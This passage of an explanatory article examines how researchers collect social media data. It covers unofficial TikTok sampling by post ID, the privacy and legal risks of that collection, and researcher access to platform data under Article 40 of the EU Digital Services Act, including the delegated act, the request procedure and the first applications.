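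They retrieved 5,157,488 posts from that hour. Counting the error messages too, they concluded that users had created about 12 million posts, so more than half had become inaccessible. They also collected the 42nd minute of every hour across a full day. In the full hour they had already collected, that minute had 97.3% as many posts as the average of the other minutes. They corrected for this and estimated 269 million posts for the whole day.

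The team retrieved only 43% of the posts from their hour. When they say the method captures more than 99% of posts, they are referring to patterns in the last 22 digits. They got this figure from the Good–Turing method, which uses the number of patterns that appear only once in a sample to estimate how many are still unseen. If 10 posts out of 10,000 have a pattern that no other post shares, the chance that the next post has a new pattern is about 10 in 10,000, so coverage is about 99.9%.

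For the original 225,000 posts, this estimate came to 99.97%. But most of those posts came from five countries, so the team later gathered posts under hashtags for Russia, Japan, Australia and India. Their list of patterns would have missed 3% to 9% of these. None of the missed posts from the Russian hashtag was labelled as coming from Russia, which makes that gap less worrying, but "more than 99%" still looks optimistic for parts of the world.

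Collection took five months, starting about two months after the chosen day, and the share of deleted posts was eight percentage points higher at the end of the hour than at the beginning. Collecting a full day of posts would have taken some 43.5 billion requests and, at the same pace, about seven years. The method is therefore too slow for following a false story during an election, unless researchers settle for a small sample or try only the patterns that most often lead to a post. TikTok could also block the method at any time by adding random digits to its post numbers.

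### Collecting without permission

Twitter had issued the tokens for the 24-hour dataset, and its terms mainly restricted what the team could share afterwards. But Steel and colleagues collected their TikTok data without going through an official channel. Their main defence is that this was necessary, because TikTok's own hashtag search stops at 1,000 results, its research API has known faults, and without a representative sample nobody can tell whether a finding about TikTok is typical. This is a good reason to collect a sample of the platform once, but a weaker one when studying a single campaign, where a researcher can often start from known accounts.

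A lawsuit can deter researchers long before a court rules on it. In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published critical reports about its moderation, and accused it of improperly accessing data and promoting false claims. The group stood by its reports and said that Musk wanted to silence criticism. In the coalition's survey two months later, 104 of the 167 respondents said they were concerned about possible legal action over their data or findings.

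A platform's permission would not resolve privacy concerns, because the posts are about its users. None of the 40 million account holders in the Twitter dataset agreed to take part. Pfeffer and colleagues acknowledge this but say that they analysed only totals and published only ID numbers. Sharing IDs also gives some protection to people who delete their tweets, since nobody can use an ID to retrieve a deleted tweet, but the team's own full copy does not offer this protection.

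Steel and colleagues published only aggregate figures, for the same reason. But they had also downloaded the videos, and they trained a classifier to estimate how many showed children. The estimate was 18% (margin 13% to 25%), or roughly 300,000 videos in the sample of one minute per hour alone. The number matters for child protection, but the team had to process many videos of children to produce it. A parent who posts a clip for a dozen friends probably doesn't expect it to end up in a research collection. The team has also released its code, so people with worse motives can run the same search.

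### Counting posts and measuring amplification

Steel and colleagues could see how many views each video had, which brought them closer to measuring amplification than a list of posts would have. In the hour they studied, the five busiest accounts each posted between 1,500 and 6,000 videos. All five had default usernames and were almost certainly automated. Measured by number of posts, these accounts would seem very influential, but their videos averaged only 1.9 views.

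Explaining a video's view count is much harder. The 410 videos that the team's software had grouped as Palestinian protest averaged 440 views, compared with about 2,500 for all videos in the hour. TikTok could have suppressed them, but the accounts may also have had fewer followers, or viewers may have swiped past. Researchers would need exposure data to tell these explanations apart.

The error messages provide rare evidence of moderation on TikTok. About 1.2% of all posts had failed what TikTok calls an audit, and 7% were under review. Since the posts were gone, the team could not tell whether moderators had removed disinformation, nudity or something harmless.

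A later study of disinformation very likely used the tweets that Paulheim's team rescued. idw's *Zunahme von Desinformation auf Twitter während Umbruchphasen* (2026) ("Increase in disinformation on Twitter during periods of upheaval"), a press release of 6 November 2026, reports that researchers from the economic research institute ZEW and the universities of Mannheim and Rotterdam analysed 1.9 million English tweets about the war in Ukraine and 6.5 million retweets, from 26 March to 18 May 2023. ZEW's *Von Twitter zu X* names Paulheim and the economist Raphaela Andres as participants in the study. Both worked on the Mannheim project, which had a collection of around eight million posts about the war.

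0.08% of the accounts were responsible for 30% of the moderate to severe disinformation that others passed on. The largest wave came between 6 and 8 April 2023, as Twitter lifted its limits on the visibility of state-controlled media. Many of the accounts were created at moments of upheaval. More than 2,400 were created on 28 October 2022, the day after Musk took over, nearly 60 times the daily average. Andres says this could point to a strategy.

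It could, but the jump would mean less if ordinary sign-ups also rose sharply that day, when the takeover was world news. Older propaganda accounts also had more time to get suspended before the team began collecting data, which would make recent ones look more common.

The April wave is the best evidence here that a platform's decision affected the spread of disinformation, but it doesn't show how. Twitter's ranking system may have shown the posts to more people, or the accounts may have posted and retweeted one another more because they expected a wider audience. Retweet counts alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Paulheim had already warned in 2025 that so much changed at Twitter in those months that a single cause is difficult to name. Comparing the wave with a calmer period would help, but his team can no longer afford to collect the data.

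## What does Article 40 of the Digital Services Act give researchers, and does it meet his concerns?

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a legal route to both kinds of data that Paulheim's team lacked, public posts for comparison and records of who saw them. Article 40(12) covers what anyone can see on a platform, and Article 40(4) covers the company's internal records. Both apply only to very large online platforms and search engines, which the Commission designates once they reach 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission added Reddit, Roblox and (as a search engine) ChatGPT in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

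Under either provision, researchers must be studying systemic risks, the kinds of harm to society that Article 34 lists. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health or minors. Someone who wants to study how slang spreads has no right to data under Article 40.

### Public posts

In the text published by the Council of the EU, Article 40(12) covers researchers at non-profit organisations as well as universities. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and ask only for what they need. The company must then give them access "without undue delay", and in real time where that is technically possible.

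Under Article 40(12), researchers apply directly to the company for publicly accessible data, and the regulator cannot apply on their behalf, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide for applicants from the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The article gives the company no formal procedure for asking to change a request, but the company has little need for one because it handles the applications itself and, in practice, decides what counts as public. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) points out that the law does not define "publicly accessible" data. It also cites a Commission status report in which researchers describe unexplained rejections and delays of weeks or months. Some platforms also ask to see draft publications before release.

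Researchers who are refused data by a company can complain to the Commission or go to court. Shortly before the German election of February 2025, a Berlin court ordered X to give researchers data, and X challenged the order. On 17 February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to let the non-profit Democracy Reporting International use its API to study risks ahead of the Hungarian elections. X had to provide access without quotas until 30 June, according to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026). The ruling gave only one applicant access to one platform, for about four months. Peers writes that EU case law has not yet settled whether individuals can enforce the DSA in court.

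The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. The fine had three grounds: X's restrictions on researchers, which breached Article 40(12), its paid blue checkmarks, and its archive of advertisements. Bekavac and Mayer present it as a penalty for the first of these. The Republican-led judiciary committee of the US House of Representatives later released a document on the case, calling it a "secret censorship ruling", although it had to be published anyway, as Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* notes.

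The Commission has also preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta broke Article 40(12) by using burdensome procedures and tools that leave researchers with incomplete or unreliable data. These are accusations, which the companies can answer before any final decision. AliExpress avoided a final decision by making binding commitments.

### What the research APIs leave out

Bekavac and Mayer measured how incomplete the data are. They set up fake accounts (sockpuppets) that mostly interacted with political content, and recorded everything the platforms sent. One account scrolled through Instagram's Explore feed from July to November 2024, before and just after the American election. The other used TikTok's For You feed in January and February 2025, around the German election. More than 200 hours of swiping yielded over 4,000 posts, all public, since these feeds recommend only public content. Between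 March and June 2025, they searched for these posts in Meta's and TikTok's research tools.

Up to about half of the posts were missing, as was up to about 83% of the metadata (information attached to a post, such as its time or number of likes). For one Instagram post, the browser received 236 pieces of information. Meta's research API delivered 100 of them, and its web page for researchers showed 14. Use was also tightly limited, in the worst case to about 1,000 requests a week.

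Users may have removed some of the missing half themselves. The Instagram posts were between four and eleven months old when the team searched for them, and if they disappeared as fast as the tweets in Pfeffer's 2022 study, between a fifth and a third would have been gone by then. Meta also gives posts different ID numbers in its research tools, so the team had to match them by other means and may have failed to recognise a few. Neither explains why metadata was missing from posts that the API did return. Both companies have changed what they release several times since, so the figures describe the tools as they were in spring 2025.

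The design resembles Pfeffer's own tests, because the researchers knew from a separate source what the API should contain. It is also open to the same complaint, and Bekavac and Mayer discuss at some length whether their fake accounts are compatible with the platforms' research terms.

### A request for exposure data

Suppose a team at a German university wants to know whether TikTok's ranking system amplified false claims about when polling stations closed. The team has 2,000 posts that fact-checkers rated false and 2,000 accurate posts about the election from accounts of similar size. For each post, it wants hourly views in the two weeks before the vote, split by region and by whether the viewer followed the account. Only TikTok has these figures, so the team would need to request them under Article 40(4).

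The rules for such requests are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), known as the delegated act. The Commission adopted it on 1 July 2025, and it took effect on 29 October. Its preamble gives examples of data that researchers can request, including "individual-level content exposure", the data behind personalised recommendations, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a feature to different users. It would help the team to request relevant tests too. View counts would show that the false posts travelled further, but that may be because people watched them for longer. If TikTok had tested a less personalised feed on some users that month, comparing them with other users could show how much the ranking contributed.

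A research team must first consider whether public data would be enough. It can request data that are also available elsewhere, but it has to justify the request. Under the delegated act, it can do so with evidence that the other source is unreliable. A team can therefore cite an audit like Pfeffer's to explain why the research API is not enough.

Next comes the application itself, which the team files through an online portal. TikTok has its EU base in Ireland, so Coimisiún na Meán decides. The team can apply there directly or go through the German regulator, whose assessment is only advisory. It must show that:

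- its members belong to a research organisation;
- they are independent of commercial interests;
- they have disclosed their funding;
- they can keep the data secure and confidential;
- they need these data, for this period, and no more;
- the research concerns systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them;
- they will publish the results free of charge.

The regulator has 80 working days to decide, and can take longer if it gives reasons. If it approves the team, it sends TikTok a "reasoned request", which sets the deadline and the form of access. TikTok then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that releasing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. Either way, it must propose an alternative. For example, it might object that hourly figures reveal how it tests new posts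 on small audiences, and offer daily figures instead.

The regulator rules on this within another 15 days. If TikTok disagrees, it has five working days to ask for mediation, which the regulator may decline. Appointing a mediator can take 20 working days, and the talks can take another 40. If they fail, the regulator's decision stands. A company that uses every step can stretch the process to nearly eight months, not counting extensions or a lawsuit, so the team might not get its data until long after the election it is studying.

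Finally, TikTok gives the team access. The regulator may let the researchers download the data, or it may require them to use a secure processing environment, where they can analyse the data but not copy it out.

### The first applications

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe a real request much like this example in *If at first you don't succeed*. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar, from two Dutch universities, asked for TikTok data on the 2024 Romanian presidential election. They suspected that hidden influencer marketing and paid live streams had unfairly amplified some candidates. They wanted public posts that TikTok's API failed to deliver, as well as internal data on reshares, reported content and moderation guidelines.

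They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, rejected their application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven conditions. Two of them had taken part in a pilot project on Article 40, and they all thought they understood it. But they could not prove that they worked at a university, because their documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages. They also failed the conditions on commercial independence, data security, the choice of data and time frame, and what they would publish.

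Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for treating the request like a grant application. It was a legal procedure, and they think they should have involved their universities' lawyers and data protection officers from the start. They also applied before the regulators had issued much of their guidance. Blaming themselves is generous, since the language rule was a formality that a translation could have fixed, and the rejection is weak evidence of whether the study was worth doing.

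By 19 May 2026 the regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official said at the time that nobody had yet obtained access, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). The regulators had still approved no applications by September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Bruns's (2026) notes on a talk about the DSA that Katrin Weller of GESIS gave in Hamburg that month. The regulators go through several rounds of questions with applicants, which may explain some of the delay.

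Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, had predicted a slow start. They took part in an 18-month pilot with the Commission and national regulators, and met several platforms. Company representatives were reluctant to share data directly, and some alluded to legal action against researchers. Pierri and colleagues also say that younger or poorer teams can struggle to get either data or funding, because funders often want to see that a project has its data before paying for it, but few researchers have the time and legal help to apply for the data without funding.

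### Measured against Pfeffer's case

Pfeffer has no known statement on Article 40, so this comparison is an inference.

The law directly addresses his question about who filters what. Exposure data are on the Commission's list, and no earlier channel, not even the Firehose, offered them to researchers. But the list is in the preamble, which helps to interpret the rules without creating a right, so companies can still dispute individual items. No request had been approved in the first ten months, so researchers have not yet been able to use the law to answer any questions.

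The law does less to let outsiders check the data. Companies must supply codebooks, which explain what each field means, and changelogs, which record changes to the system, though a special rule applies where these would create a serious vulnerability. Such documents would have saved Pfeffer some trouble, since Twitter never told users of its 1% sample that it selected tweets by the millisecond. Meta also left out important information when it worked with about two dozen prominent researchers on the 2020 American election. According to Pierri and colleagues, a later independent study found that this research made Meta's platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally were, because it did not reveal temporary changes to the algorithms. Codebooks and changelogs might prevent a repeat of this.

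Still, a changelog comes from the company too. Regulators can demand data and an explanation of how a ranking system works and how the company tests it, but Article 40 gives researchers no right to plant test posts or check the data they receive against a second source. Researchers could do some of this anyway. If a sockpuppet account saw a certain video at 9:14 one morning, the exposure data should include that view, and if many such views are missing, something is wrong with the data. They could also check the data against viewing histories donated by volunteers. Regulators would have to let researchers bring these records into the secure environment or request enough detail to find the accounts. In the example above, the team asked only for totals per post, which protects users but makes this kind of check nearly impossible.

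The company still controls access to public posts, though it now risks a fine or a court order. A regulator controls access to internal data, so the company cannot withdraw that access when it changes owners or wants more revenue. This is the clearest improvement over the Academic API. The regulator can end access only if it finds that the researcher no longer meets the conditions, and it must hear from the researcher first.

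Most of the large platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator handles most of the requests. Goanta and Iamnitchi report that national regulators are short of resources, as Pfeffer and his co-authors feared in their 2026 book. The concern in the 2014 *Science* commentary was about researchers with a special relationship to a company. Vetting could privilege a different group, researchers whose universities employ enough lawyers.

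### Privacy, trade secrets and academic freedom

While the rules were being made, platforms objected that their data were highly sensitive and that researchers would handle them carelessly. According to Bruns's notes, Weller answered that the same companies regularly sell such data. This is a fair point about the companies' motives, but it doesn't remove the risk to users, because a list of the videos someone watched can reveal their politics, illnesses or sexuality.

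The law limits what data researchers can get and what they can do with it. They have to assess the risks to users in advance, and regulators can require them to work in an environment that logs every access. Pfeffer has little reason to object, since he holds up the General Data Protection Regulation as a model. But these limits also make it hard for others to check the results. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect contracts to bar teams from sharing the data with anyone else, and they wonder whether ordinary peer review can work for the most sensitive material. Since regulators must publish an overview of every reasoned request, a second team could at least apply for the same data, though it would also have to wait 80 working days.

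The delegated act limits how far companies can use trade secrets to resist giving access. It states that commercial considerations do not automatically justify refusing access, only changing how the company provides it. The regulator must weigh how likely and how severe the harm would be, and whether a secure environment already prevents it. Some companies suggested to Pierri and colleagues that researchers should submit hypotheses and let the platform test them. That would protect trade secrets, but only the company would see the data, which Pfeffer has complained about since 2014.

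The objection reflects a real security concern. Someone who knew exactly how a ranking system works could exploit it, much as Pfeffer's team flooded Twitter's 1% sample, so there is a case for confidentiality even when the company's profits are not at stake.

The objection that Article 40 narrows academic freedom is harder to answer. Researchers normally choose their own questions, but here the law sets the subject and an official judges whether the project fits. Platforms have already used this condition to reject researchers under Article 40(12), arguing that a project did not exclusively serve the study of systemic risks in the EU. Bekavac and Mayer list nutrition science and marketing among the fields that rely on platform data to study questions unrelated to the platforms.

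The Commission says the framework enshrines academic freedom. In support of that view, the risks it covers are broad enough to include most research on disinformation, and Article 40 does not forbid other ways of collecting data. Protecting an election is also a stronger reason than curiosity to override the wishes of a company, and sometimes those of a user.

But the condition fits badly with Pfeffer's best-known work. His team collected a full day of Twitter posts as a baseline for many kinds of later studies, most of which nobody had thought of yet. An applicant who requested a day of posts for that purpose would struggle to show that every post was necessary. A team studying disinformation could perhaps argue that it needs a random sample of ordinary posts to tell whether false claims are common or spread unusually fast. A linguist who wants the same posts to study slang cannot make that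 argument, and still depends on whatever the company chooses to offer.
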